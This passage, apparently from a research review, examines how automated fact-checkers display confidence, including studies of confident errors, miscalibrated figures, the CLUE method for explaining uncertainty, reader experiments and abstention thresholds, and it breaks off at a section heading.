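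However, a difference in starting points should affect correct and wrong responses equally, and here the effect of confidence depended on correctness. This suggests there may be an additional penalty for confident errors. Any such penalty is tiny, because the interaction accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in trust change that other factors left unexplained. The angry reactions in the interviews were to imagined errors, and people may have overestimated how strongly they would react to real ones.

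A single screenshot may also not be enough to show how trust erodes. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had people play a 60-question betting game. For each question, a simulated AI gave an answer and a confidence figure, and the player bet up to 10 cents that the answer was right or wrong. The game then revealed the result. The questions had fictional premises, so players could not look up the answers.

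The control group saw confidence figures that generally matched the AI's performance. Another group saw the same kind of figures except on questions 11 to 15, where the AI was wrong every time with 70–100% confidence. Average bets were 7 cents in the control group and 5 cents in the group that saw the confident errors. Those players also became worse at telling when the AI was right, with 78% of their decisions correct compared with 89%. Their bets stayed lower through the remaining 45 questions, even though the confidence figures were reliable again.

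One confident error had no statistically significant effect on later bets, but three did. When the AI made confident errors only on mathematics or only on trivia, players bet less on both kinds of question, although the drop was smaller for the kind without confident errors. A fact-checking system that is confidently wrong about a few health claims might therefore lose readers' trust on economic claims as well.

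Even a calibrated fact-checker will be wrong on about one in twenty of the verdicts it gives at 95% confidence. Such confident errors are far more common in systems that express confidence only through wording, as Sadi and colleagues showed by counting wrong answers given without hedging.

Readers of fact-checks may also learn about errors less often than participants in these experiments, who found out straight away. If a system wrongly labels a political claim false, readers are not shown the right answer afterward, and those who saw the label may never see a published correction. Some who do see it will dispute it. An error that readers never discover does not reduce their trust in the system and leaves them with a false belief.

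### Should the figure err on the low side?

Warren and her colleagues conclude that conservative confidence indicators may be preferable for chatbots, because people consider it worse to follow wrong advice than to ignore correct advice. This recommendation is sound if the system is overconfident. When 80% of the verdicts are correct, lowering the displayed confidence from 95% to 80% calibrates it. But showing 70% for those verdicts would also be miscalibrated, and it has its own drawbacks.

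One group in the betting game saw five underconfident answers, all correct but with confidence of only 10–40%. These players lowered their bets less than players who saw confident errors, but their earnings suffered almost as much, so measuring trust alone would make underconfidence look much safer than it was. After question 15, players earned 5.2 cents a question in the control group, 4.2 after the underconfident answers and 4.0 after the confident errors.

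Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested an AI that understated its confidence throughout a task. Their 126 participants identified the city in each photograph as New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own. The AI's accuracy was 70% throughout, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

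| Average confidence shown | How often people adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (understated) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overstated) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

Understating the AI's confidence by 10 points nearly halved the benefit of its help, mainly because people rejected more of its correct advice. Overstating it by 10 points did about as much damage because they accepted more of its errors. These results don't favour understating confidence over overstating it, but identifying a city is a low-stakes task, and people might weigh the two kinds of mistake differently for a medical claim.

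Only 28.6% of participants who saw understated confidence recognised that it was understated, and 26.2% of those who saw overstated confidence recognised that it was overstated. Most thought the figures were about right. They had no feedback on their answers, as is usual for people reading fact-checks.

A publisher's note saying that its figures are cautious may not solve this. Li and colleagues tried something similar with another 126 people. They told participants whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, explained what that meant, and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs. About three-quarters then recognised the miscalibration. But accuracy still rose by only 7.0 points with understated confidence, compared with 12.5 with calibrated confidence. People lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its confidence figures, rather than mentally adding 10 points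 to each figure. A note that presented the caution as deliberate might work better than one that called the AI "unconfident", which can sound like a lack of skill.

When errors do more harm, readers can raise the threshold at which they accept a verdict, just as a platform can when it labels claims, so greater harm does not by itself justify showing a lower figure. If accepting a wrong verdict does a reader twice as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the threshold is about 67%. If the system then shows a 75% verdict as 65%, the reader rejects it, although accepting it would have been better on average. Lowering the figure counts the harm of errors twice, because the threshold already reflects it.

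This argument assumes that readers treat the figure as a probability and apply a threshold to it. Readers who give any percentage too much weight might do better with a lower figure. Dhuliawala and colleagues cite an experiment in which uncalibrated confidence improved the joint performance of people and AI, although the experiment did not track the effects over time.

A designer who adjusts the confidence figure to compensate for readers' mistakes has to know which mistakes they make. If the designer lowers the figure from 85% to 75%, someone who took "85%" as proof that the system had checked the claim may take "75%" the same way, while someone who correctly reads the figure as a probability will underestimate the verdict. Writing "about 85 in 100 verdicts like this are correct" would address the misunderstanding directly, provided that tests of the system support the number.

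## Explaining why the system is uncertain

Readers who see a note such as "about 85 in 100 verdicts like this are correct" learn how often to expect a mistake, but not what might be wrong with the verdict in front of them. Many fact-checkers want a tool to explain why it is uncertain, but systems that give reasons usually explain the verdict instead.

### Reasons for the verdict and reasons for doubt

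A verdict explanation gives reasons for the verdict, while an uncertainty explanation describes what in the evidence raises or lowers the system's confidence in it. Suppose the system in the Acme example finds one source that places Alder in Belgium and another that places it in France, and answers "false" with 60% confidence. Its verdict explanation might be "Mira founded Acme and was born in Alder, which is in Belgium." Its uncertainty explanation might be "The sources disagree about whether Alder is in Belgium or France," which, unlike the verdict explanation, would prompt a reader to look up Alder.

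A verdict explanation can quote its sources accurately and still mislead by leaving out opposing evidence. *Show me the evidence*, the January 2026 experiment in which Warren and colleagues used the windmill claim, also included the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, which the system wrongly judged true. The verdict explanation quoted part of a passage about how "the vast majority of brands" sell tea bags that contain plastic, but left out the sentence just before it, "Yes, but not all tea bags." The uncertainty explanation for the same verdict included that sentence and gave it as a reason for doubt.

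### What verdict explanations achieve

Readers tend to like explanations of a verdict, but these have done little to make readers' judgments more accurate. *Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations on 406 people, including crowdworkers and journalists. Participants judged news articles on a dashboard that showed each article's source and an AI system's truthfulness rating. Of the participants, 133 saw nothing else, 140 also saw a readability score and highlighted passages, and the other 133 saw a written justification of the rating.

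Participants found both the highlights and the written justifications significantly more useful and easier to understand than the rating alone. When asked what else they wanted, 20.3% of those who saw only the rating requested an explanation of it, compared with 10.0% of those who had highlights and 8.3% of those who had a written justification.

The results for accuracy were less clear. Median accuracy was higher with written justifications, but individual results varied more. The paper says in one place that explanations improved performance, but concludes elsewhere that they do not consistently improve it and can make people overconfident. It reports no statistical test of the differences in accuracy, so the second conclusion is safer.

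The justifications may also have been better than a real system's, because people wrote them. Schmitt and colleagues used expert annotations and material from the fact-checking site Snopes to simulate an ideal system. No group saw the system's confidence in its rating, so the study cannot show how explanations and confidence figures work together.

Earlier experiments had similar results. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues, 2021) tested warnings from a hypothetical system that combined AI with crowdsourcing. The warnings made people more discerning about what they were willing to share, with or without an explanation. Adding explanations seemed to help a little more, but the evidence was only suggestive, and explanations did not raise people's stated trust in the warnings. In *Machine Learning Explanations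 to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2020), people with an AI assistant that gave explanations reviewed news better than people with no assistant, but not significantly better than people whose assistant gave no explanations.

Better justifications might not solve this. An explanation helps readers catch errors only if it is less convincing when the verdict is wrong, and a language model can argue fluently for a wrong verdict as easily as for a right one. An explanation of why the system is uncertain is more likely to help, if it gives more reasons for doubt when the verdict is less reliable.

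### How CLUE writes an uncertainty explanation

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* introduced CLUE, a method that traces a model's uncertainty to conflicts and agreements in the evidence. CLUE takes a claim with two or three passages of evidence. It needs no extra training but requires access to the model's internal calculations, so it cannot explain the uncertainty of a closed commercial chatbot.

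CLUE first scores the model's uncertainty as the entropy of its probabilities for three labels: "supports", "refutes" and "neutral". It then looks for phrases that the model connected with one another. When a language model processes a word, it gives different weights to the other words in the text. These weights are called attention, and many units known as attention heads compute them in parallel. CLUE selects the head in the model's final layer that mattered most to the verdict. For a word p in the claim and a word q in a passage, it averages the attention in both directions:

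link(p, q) = ½ × (attention from p to q + attention from q to p)

A clustering algorithm groups strongly linked words, and neighbouring words within a group become a phrase. This produces pairs of linked phrases, and each pair has a strength. CLUE looks for pairs between the claim and each passage, and between the passages. In the Acme example, it might link "born in France" in the claim with "a town in Belgium" in one passage, and "a town in Belgium" with "a city in France" in the other passage.

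Next, a separate model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The researchers used GPT-4o, which cost about 0.3 cents per claim. An open model performed almost as well.

Finally, CLUE keeps the three strongest pairs, and the original model writes a verdict and an explanation based on them. In the simpler version of CLUE, the prompt contains the labelled pairs and three worked examples. The other version uses the same prompt but also steers the model's attention towards the chosen phrases as it writes. To choose which attention heads to steer, the researchers switched off one head at a time on 300 examples and picked the 100 that affected uncertainty most. In those heads, CLUE multiplies the attention given to words outside the chosen phrases by 0.01, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 100%. A head that gave the chosen phrases 10% of its attention would then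 give them about 92%.

Either version took about 17 seconds per claim on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 15 seconds for asking the model to explain its uncertainty. Almost all of that time went into writing the explanation, so a designer could show the verdict first and add the explanation when it is ready.

The method selects phrases from the attention head that mattered most to the verdict, but the phrases that most affect a verdict are not always the ones that make it uncertain. Attention may also be a poor guide to what the model used. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the thesis of CLUE's first author, reports that attention and other common methods were of little use for identifying whether a model had relied on the text it was given.

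The phrases can also be too short to make sense. The researchers checked 150 pairs by hand and found that 35 contained an incomplete or unclear phrase, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D". GPT-4o labelled 129 of the 150 correctly, or 86%. If its errors are independent, more than a third of claims would have at least one wrong label among their three pairs. Of the 21 wrong labels, 13 were for pairs mentioned in the final explanation.

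CLUE can explain only some kinds of uncertainty. If a search finds nothing, CLUE cannot explain the uncertainty because there are no phrases to link. It also cannot report a conflict between the passages and what the model learned in training, even though that knowledge can strongly affect a verdict.

### Whether the explanation matches the model's doubt

An uncertainty explanation can sound sensible without describing what made the model uncertain. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what influenced the model, and plausible if people find it convincing.

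To test faithfulness, the CLUE researchers inserted a random adjective or adverb into the claim or evidence and ran the model again. For example, "Mira founded Acme" might become "Mira secretly founded Acme". They measured how much the model's uncertainty changed and checked whether the new explanation mentioned the inserted word. A faithful explanation should mention "secretly" if the word made the model much less sure, and should usually leave it out if it made no difference.

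They made 12 such changes to each of 600 examples from HealthVer, a dataset of health claims, and 600 from DRUID, a dataset of claims from fact-checking websites. The score is the correlation between the change in uncertainty and whether the explanation mentioned the word. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means explanations mentioned influential words no more often than unimportant ones.

| Model and dataset | Simply asking for an explanation | CLUE, prompt only | CLUE with steering |
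|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| OLMo, HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Gemma, HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Qwen, DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo, DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma, DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

When the researchers simply asked the models to explain their uncertainty, the explanations were more likely to mention words that had little effect on it. CLUE reversed this, but even its best correlation was about 0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the variation.

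The researchers treat each 0.01 of correlation as a gap of about one percentage point between how often explanations mention more influential words and how often they mention less influential ones. A correlation of 0.10 could then mean that explanations mention 55% of the more influential words and 45% of the less influential ones. But this rule works only if explanations mention about half of the inserted words. If they mention 10%, the same correlation would correspond to roughly 13% and 7%.

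The statistical tests also overstate the certainty of the results because they treat all 7,200 changes in each dataset as independent, although each group of 12 comes from the same example. In the worst case, where the 12 changes to each example are no more informative than one, the three DRUID results with steering would still be statistically significant at the 5% level, but none of the HealthVer results would.

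The choice of model may matter more than CLUE does. The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained to reason step by step, on HealthVer. When they simply asked it for an explanation, its correlation was 0.12, higher than any CLUE result in the table. With CLUE and steering, its correlation was 0.18. All the models had between 9 and 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

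The models' explanations often left out the phrase pairs that CLUE supplied. With steering, Qwen's explanations on HealthVer covered 44% of the supplied pairs, and 53% of the pairs they mentioned were not among those supplied. OLMo's explanations covered at most 23%.

This test captures only one aspect of faithfulness. An explanation could mention an inserted word only because it quotes a phrase containing that word. In the thesis's separate experiments on models' step-by-step reasoning, training a model to do better on one faithfulness test that altered the text usually did not improve its results on others.

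### What the human raters preferred

Twelve people also ranked explanations of the model's uncertainty for ten claims each. For every claim, they ranked three explanations by helpfulness, coverage, consistency, lack of redundancy and overall quality. Two came from the two versions of CLUE, and the third came from simply asking the model.

The paper reports that raters put a CLUE explanation first 67–78% of the time and the alternative first 24–34% of the time, depending on the criterion and dataset. These figures are weaker evidence for CLUE than they appear, because two of the three explanations came from CLUE. If raters had chosen at random, they would have put a CLUE explanation first about 67% of the time.

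| Criterion | CLUE ranked first | Alternative ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67% | 33% |
| Helpfulness | 73% | 28% |
| Coverage | 72% | 28% |
| Consistency | 72% | 29% |
| Lack of redundancy | 76% | 25% |
| Overall quality | 68% | 33% |

The result for overall quality is almost exactly what random choice would produce. CLUE does slightly better on the other criteria, but with only 120 rankings per criterion, even the largest gap could be due to chance.

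The raters also disagreed about helpfulness, with agreement never exceeding 0.08 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The thesis describes the prompt-only version as more helpful and suggests that steering increases faithfulness but reduces plausibility. But the average ranks for helpfulness slightly favoured steering (1.87 against 1.89, where lower is better), and a difference that small among 12 raters supports neither view.

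All three explanations were about uncertainty, so these ratings cannot show whether explaining the uncertainty helps readers more than explaining the verdict or giving no explanation.

### Testing the explanations on readers

Warren and colleagues made that comparison in the January 2026 experiment. They recruited 208 native English speakers online and asked them to imagine that their job was to publish assessments of claims. Participants had five minutes for each of eight real claims. They saw the AI system's verdict and a certainty figure, and could click to reveal two passages of evidence. They then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research.

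The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. Seventy saw uncertainty explanations produced with CLUE, 69 saw verdict explanations, and 69 saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the certainty figure. The researchers lightly edited the explanations to make their structure and length consistent.

Four of the system's eight verdicts were correct and four were wrong. In each group, two verdicts had high certainty (above 50%) and two had low certainty. The table shows how often participants used the system's verdict.

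| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation | All participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| Wrong verdicts | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% | 35.7% |
| High certainty | 57.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% | 62.6% |
| Low certainty | 45.7% | 50.0% | 43.8% | 46.5% |

Participants were much more likely to use correct verdicts than wrong ones, but the type of explanation made no detectable difference. People who saw uncertainty explanations used slightly fewer wrong verdicts than those who saw verdict explanations, but they also used fewer correct ones. Participants made the right choice, meaning they used a correct verdict or did more research on a wrong one, 69.6% of the time with uncertainty explanations, 68.3% with verdict explanations and 68.7% with none. The experiment was only large enough to detect medium-sized effects, so a small benefit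 is still possible.

Participants rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than no explanation, with averages of 3.80 for uncertainty explanations, 3.88 for verdict explanations and 3.32 for none on a five-point scale. As in the study by Schmitt and colleagues, higher ratings did not mean that participants made better decisions with the explanations.

The certainty figure appears to have influenced participants, since they used 62.6% of high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of low-certainty ones. But each claim always appeared with the same figure, so differences between the claims could explain part of this gap. For example, the system rated a claim about support for background checks on gun buyers "true" with high certainty, and the evidence repeated the claim almost word for word. Participants might have accepted that verdict at any level of certainty. A stronger test would show different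 people the same claim and evidence with different figures.

The certainty figure could not have helped participants much, because it averaged 52% for the four correct verdicts and 57% for the four wrong ones. By design, the study had equal numbers of correct and wrong verdicts at each certainty level, so someone who accepted every high-certainty verdict and rejected every low-certainty one would have been right half the time.

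The experiment also cannot show whether displaying confidence is better than hiding it, because every participant saw a certainty figure, including those in the "no explanation" group. Testing this would require another group that saw the verdict and the evidence without the figure.

### Evidence within easy reach

After each decision, participants selected the information they had used. They could choose more than one source.

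| Information | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| Evidence | 67.8% |
| Explanation | 51.8% |
| System's verdict | 41.1% |
| Certainty figure | 31.0% |
| Own knowledge | 20.3% |

People selected evidence most often, whether the verdict was right or wrong and whether certainty was high or low. Reported use of the certainty figure was only slightly higher, at 34.8%, in the group given no explanation of the uncertainty. Some people in that group may have selected "explanation" instead, because the explanation they saw repeated the figure. People also don't always notice what influences them, so these answers may understate the figure's effect.

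Participants looked at the evidence far more than people usually do. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which an AI system linked to outside websites and only 10–28% of participants clicked the links. Here, the passages were short and appeared on the same page. Participants were also paid to assess claims, so someone scrolling through a feed would probably open fewer.

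The researchers first planned to ask participants whether each claim was true or false. In a trial with a few people, participants focused on the evidence and paid little attention to the AI system, because they could answer without it. The researchers then changed the question and added the time limit to direct attention back to the system. Participants in the main experiment still used the evidence more than any other source.

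Some participants read the explanations in place of some of the evidence. In the group without explanations, 83% opened all the evidence passages, compared with 55% of those who saw uncertainty explanations and 57% of those who saw verdict explanations. Reading less did not detectably increase their use of wrong verdicts, perhaps because the explanations quoted the passages directly. Several participants described comparing the explanations with the passages, and one wrote that reading the explanation helped to "spot errors in the AI's logic".

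Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence made up for differences between the explanations. This is plausible, but every group had access to the same evidence, so the experiment did not test it. A group with explanations but no evidence might have relied much more on wrong verdicts.

The evidence was also unusually easy to use. Some passages came from published fact-checks and stated the conclusion. One, about a supposed satanic-themed hotel in Texas, included the sentence "The claim is fabricated." Another confirmed that Lagan Valley is one of the least wooded areas in Northern Ireland, a claim the system had judged false with 78% certainty. Participants still accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts, and readers who have to work through several long articles would find such errors harder to catch.

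Participants also had little information about who wrote the passages, because the researchers left out the sources' names to keep opinions of the sources from affecting the results. The researchers told participants to assume that all the evidence was reasonably reliable, but many found it hard to trust evidence without knowing where it came from. Some took statistics as a sign of credibility, which could easily mislead them because a poor source can quote figures too. Both passages about tea bags came from companies that sell plastic-free ones. This was apparent from the text, but a label would have made it clearer. In the study by Schmitt and colleagues, about 69% of answers about how people judge an article's reliability mentioned the source's reputation.

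People who trusted the system less tended to use the evidence more (a correlation of −0.29), and people who trusted it more tended to use the explanations more (0.26). Both correlations were weak, and they do not show whether distrust led people to the evidence or the evidence made them distrust the system. Even so, explanations may have the least effect on the most sceptical readers, and readers who trust the system may not open the passages that would reveal its errors.

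### Why some readers found the explanations confusing

Some participants found the uncertainty explanations hard to follow. One described the system as helpful on some claims but "very contradictory and confused" on others. Several things about the explanations may account for this. Each explanation gave three reasons, and the table counts how many raised or lowered the system's certainty in its verdict.

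| Claim | System's verdict | Certainty | Reasons that raised certainty | Reasons that lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most gun owners support background checks | True (correct) | 76% | 3 | 0 |
| A satanic-themed hotel is opening in Texas | False (correct) | 67% | 1 | 2 |
| A scone can have a third of a day's calories | True (correct) | 35% | 3 | 0 |
| A windmill may never repay the energy used to build it | False (correct) | 31% | 1 | 2 |
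| All tea bags contain harmful microplastics | True (wrong) | 73% | 0 | 3 |
| Lagan Valley is among the least wooded areas | False (wrong) | 78% | 0 | 3 |
| Only Ronaldo wore no rainbow armband at Euro 2020 | True (wrong) | 29% | 0 | 3 |
| The economy is college students' top issue | False (wrong) | 49% | 1 | 2 |

For three of the eight claims, the reasons contradicted the confidence figure beside them. The system reported 73% confidence for the tea bag claim and 78% for the Lagan Valley claim, but gave only reasons for doubt. For the scone claim, it gave only reasons to be sure, although its reported confidence was just 35%.

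One likely cause is that the prompt for the explanation contained the claim, the evidence and the three labelled pairs, but not the certainty score. The reasons also had no weights, so readers could not tell whether one strong reason outweighed two weak ones. Figures such as "31% certainty" add to the problem because their meaning is unclear.

In all three cases where the reasons contradicted the certainty figure, the reasons were the better guide. They supported the correct verdict on the scone and cast doubt on the two wrong ones. A participant who ignored the figure and counted reasons would have made the right choice on six of the eight claims, compared with four for one who followed the figure. Eight claims are too few to show that counting reasons works in general, and participants had no way of knowing which to trust when the reasons and the figure conflicted.

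The wording was another obstacle, especially when the verdict was "false". Evidence that agrees with a claim then makes the system less certain that the claim is false, so readers have to reverse the meaning of "agree" to see how it affects the verdict. The hotel explanation was even more confusing. It stated that the pictures of the hotel came from an AI art tool, and that this would "increase AI system uncertainty that the claim is false", when it should have made the system more certain that the claim was false.

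Short phrases taken out of context caused similar problems. A headline in the windmill evidence denied that a professor had said a windmill will "never generate" the energy invested in it. The explanation treated the whole headline as evidence against the claim, but treated part of it as evidence for the claim because the words matched. The explanation's third reason was that "expended to" in the evidence matched "invested in building" in the claim. That match shows that the two texts share a subject, but not whether the claim is true.

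The explanations also contained plain errors. The explanation for the Ronaldo claim attributed its quotations to the first passage, but the important ones came from the second, so someone who checked the first passage would not have found them. Many participants opened the evidence, so clear references to the right passage would be a simple improvement.

A better explanation might be much shorter. For the tea-bag claim, it could be "Many tea bags contain plastic, but both sources describe brands that do not, so 'all' is probably wrong." This points readers to the word that matters without making them work out what raises or lowers the system's certainty. It also shows that the system should have reconsidered its verdict instead of calling the claim "true" with 73% certainty and listing the reasons to doubt it.

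## Saying "unsure" or withholding the verdict

When most of the evidence gives a system reasons to doubt its verdict, as with the tea bags, it could decline to give one, which researchers call abstention. In the simplest version, the designer sets a threshold, such as 80%, and the system gives a verdict only if its confidence is at least that high. Otherwise it answers "unsure" or shows nothing. Readers don't have to interpret a percentage, but the designer decides for them how much doubt is enough to withhold a verdict.

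Abstention is different from the verdict "not enough evidence", which is a finding about the claim. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a system that can withhold any verdict, including "not enough information", if its confidence is low.

### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe how a system with a threshold performs. Coverage is the share of claims it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

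coverage = claims answered / all claims

selective risk = wrong answers / claims answered

Of the 200 verdicts in the earlier calibration example, the system gave 40 at 60% confidence, 60 at 80% and 100 at 95%.

| Threshold | Claims answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 56 | 100% | 28% |
| 80% | 160 | 38 | 80% | 24% |
| 95% | 100 | 20 | 50% | 20% |

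Raising the threshold lowers both numbers. Even at a threshold of 95%, one in five of the verdicts shown is wrong, because this system is overconfident. The system also withholds 100 verdicts at that threshold, 64 of which were correct.

A lower selective risk doesn't always leave readers better off, because somebody still has to judge the withheld claims. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that when a declined case passes to another decision maker, what matters is the combined result. Suppose readers judge the withheld claims themselves and get 60% of them right, about the same share as Tafur and Sarkar's participants did without labels. The system and its readers together then judge 144 of the 200 claims correctly with no abstention, 146 with a threshold of 80%, and only 140 with a threshold of 95%, even though the 95% threshold has the lowest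 selective risk.

In this example, the system should abstain only on the claims where its confidence is 60%, because it is right on 55% of them and readers would be right on 60%. Real readers might do worse than that, since withheld claims are probably harder than average. They might also do better, if seeing "unsure" prompts them to look for evidence.

### Whether a threshold removes the errors

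A threshold helps only if wrong verdicts tend to have lower confidence than correct ones. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared several confidence scores for the small model Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. When the 20% of answers with the lowest confidence were withheld, 36.9% of the remaining answers were wrong using a score based on the average likelihood of the words in the answer. Using a score from asking the model to verify its own answer, 27.1% were wrong.

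The difference was much larger for a designer willing to accept a 10% error rate. The model could have answered fewer than 1% of the questions using the first score and 46% using the second. But self-verification did worse than a score based on the total likelihood of the words on TruthfulQA, the questions that invite common misconceptions. When the model answered 80% of those questions, 39.5% of its answers were wrong with self-verification, compared with 37.5% with the likelihood score.

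Abstention can be harmful when it is based on a poor confidence score. In Abdaljalil and colleagues' system, a language model splits a claim or question into conditions and marks the critical ones. A second model estimates how strongly the evidence supports and contradicts each condition. The system's confidence is the largest gap between support and contradiction for any critical condition.

The paper concludes that abstention substantially reduces error, but its results are less favourable when models withhold few answers. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, all six language models had a higher error rate among the answers they gave when they withheld 20% than when they answered everything. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 51.5% to 56%, which means that about two-thirds of the answers it withheld were correct, compared with 44% of those it gave. The error rate fell only when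 the system withheld many more answers.

The confidence formula may partly explain this, because one well-supported condition is enough for a high score. For example, if someone asked the system whether the founder of Acme was born in France, it might find strong evidence that Mira founded Acme but nothing about her birthplace. Under the rules for PubMedQA, it would then answer "yes" with high confidence.

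The paper's other test used SciFact, a collection of scientific claims. Selective risk fell from about 60% at full coverage to 51% at 80% coverage, but this result is hard to use because the test didn't measure performance on claims with a definite answer. When the researchers switched off the evidence check, the system defaulted to a non-committal verdict for every claim and scored 100%, which could happen only if the correct label for every claim was "not enough information".

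Selective risk also combines mistakes that may not be equally important. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that look for made-up references in academic papers. One tool, bibtex-updater, could not verify 12–14% of the entries. Leaving those out raised the share of made-up references it caught from 82% to 99%, but the tool still wrongly flagged about 5% of genuine references. Likewise, a fact-checker that abstains could miss fewer false claims but call true ones false just as often.

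### Letting the model decide when to answer

A designer can also leave the decision to the language model instead of setting a threshold. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* describes a system that does this. The model, GPT-5.4, has up to eight rounds to search the web and two collections of academic papers, and to run code. It then returns "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain", along with a confidence figure, its reasoning and the type of source it relied on. It returns "uncertain" when it judges that the evidence doesn't justify a definite verdict.

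The test had 95 claims, 57 true and 38 false, from eight areas including history, medicine and common misconceptions. The paper compared the system with three others that used the same model but had to give a verdict on every claim.

| System | Claims answered | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy on answered claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 95 | 92 | 3 | 96.8% |
| Model reasoning step by step | 95 | 92 | 3 | 96.8% |
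| Model with web search | 95 | 93 | 2 | 97.9% |
| System that can abstain | 89 | 87 | 2 | 97.8% |

The system that could abstain made as many errors as the one with web search and gave six fewer correct answers. Since the web-search system made only two errors, it must have answered correctly at least four of the six claims on which the other abstained. Compared with web search, the abstaining system covered fewer claims without making fewer errors, although the paper presents its result as a trade-off between coverage and accuracy.

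The claims were probably too easy to show what abstention can do. The model was right 97% of the time without any tools, so abstention could prevent only about three errors. The system relied on web pages, news or forums for five of the six claims on which it withheld a verdict, which the paper presents as a sign of caution about weak sources. But the system relied on such sources for most of the other claims too, so this is weak evidence of caution.

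Small changes to a model's instructions can also affect how often it abstains. In the test of reference checkers, Claude Sonnet's rate of "uncertain" answers rose from 2.0% to 8.7% when the researchers changed the wording. A designer who relies on the model to decide when to abstain therefore has to measure coverage again after every change to the prompt.

Models may also abstain too rarely. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) observed people checking articles against datasets with an AI tool. The tool called a claim "unverifiable" in only one of 79 checks, and never for the one claim that the data could not settle. Participants labeled that claim correctly in three of five attempts, but five attempts are too few for a precise comparison with the tool. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* cites a similar pattern in question answering, where large models tended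 to answer wrongly instead of abstaining when the supplied text was insufficient. Small models sometimes abstained or made mistakes even when the text was sufficient.

### How people reacted when ChatGPT was unsure

Even a well-chosen "unsure" is useful only if readers take it as a reason to suspend judgement. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) provide some of the most direct evidence in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 real political headlines. Half were true, and half favoured each party. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

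Within each half, one group saw no fact checks, another always saw ChatGPT's, a third could click a button to see ChatGPT's, and a fourth saw fact checks written by people. The researchers produced ChatGPT's fact checks by asking GPT-3.5 whether each headline was likely to be true. They then sorted its replies into three categories.

| | ChatGPT said true | ChatGPT was unsure | ChatGPT said false |
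|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

Seeing ChatGPT's fact checks did not improve discernment. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who always saw them than among those who saw none, though the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 10.0 points lower to 0.9 higher). Among people with the button, it was 0.3 points lower than among those who saw none.

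Fact checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points, but this result can't be fairly compared with the AI results. The human fact checks were correct, opened by stating plainly that the claim was true or false, and commented on the publisher's reputation. The researchers also collected that group's data at least a year after the others'.

The results showed two notable changes in belief when broken down by ChatGPT's answer. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT labeled false fell by 12.75 points (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 18.7), and belief in the two false headlines for which its answer was unsure rose by 9.12 points (1.7 to 16.4). Willingness to share those two false headlines also rose, by 9.8 points, and willingness to share the three headlines it correctly labeled true rose by 11.1 points.

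The wrong verdicts lowered discernment more than the unsure ones did. Four of the 20 true headlines lost 12.75 points each, which lowered discernment by about 2.6 points. Two of the 20 false headlines gained 9.12 points each, which lowered it by another 0.9. Together these account for most of the 4.5-point drop.

The finding about "unsure" also rests on only two false headlines. The researchers reported no significant change in belief in the 13 true headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about, although a general tendency to read "unsure" as "true" should have been easier to detect there. Something particular to the two false headlines, or to ChatGPT's replies about them, could explain the rise. Alternatively, "unsure" may pull people towards the middle, which would raise belief in a headline that most people reject but have little effect on one that about half already accept.

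Of the 15 headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about, 13 were true, so people who took "unsure" as a hint that a headline was true would usually have been right. The true headlines were more recent than the false ones, so the model's training data may not have covered the events. DeVerna and colleagues call this the "breaking news problem". A system with this weakness would return "unsure" most often for new events, whether or not the reports were accurate.

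People in the group with the button could choose which fact checks to open. About half of them opened nearly all the fact checks, and the other half opened only a few. People who opened the fact check for a false headline were more likely to believe the headline than those who didn't, by 28 points when ChatGPT was unsure and by 29 points even when it correctly said "false". The fact checks probably did not cause this difference, because people chose which ones to open and may have looked up headlines they already believed.

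GPT-3.5 is now very old and answered without searching the web, so its error rates are weak evidence about current fact-checkers. The participants' reactions are more likely to apply to current systems too, since these can still answer "unsure" or wrongly label a claim false.

### "Lack of Evidence" and "false"

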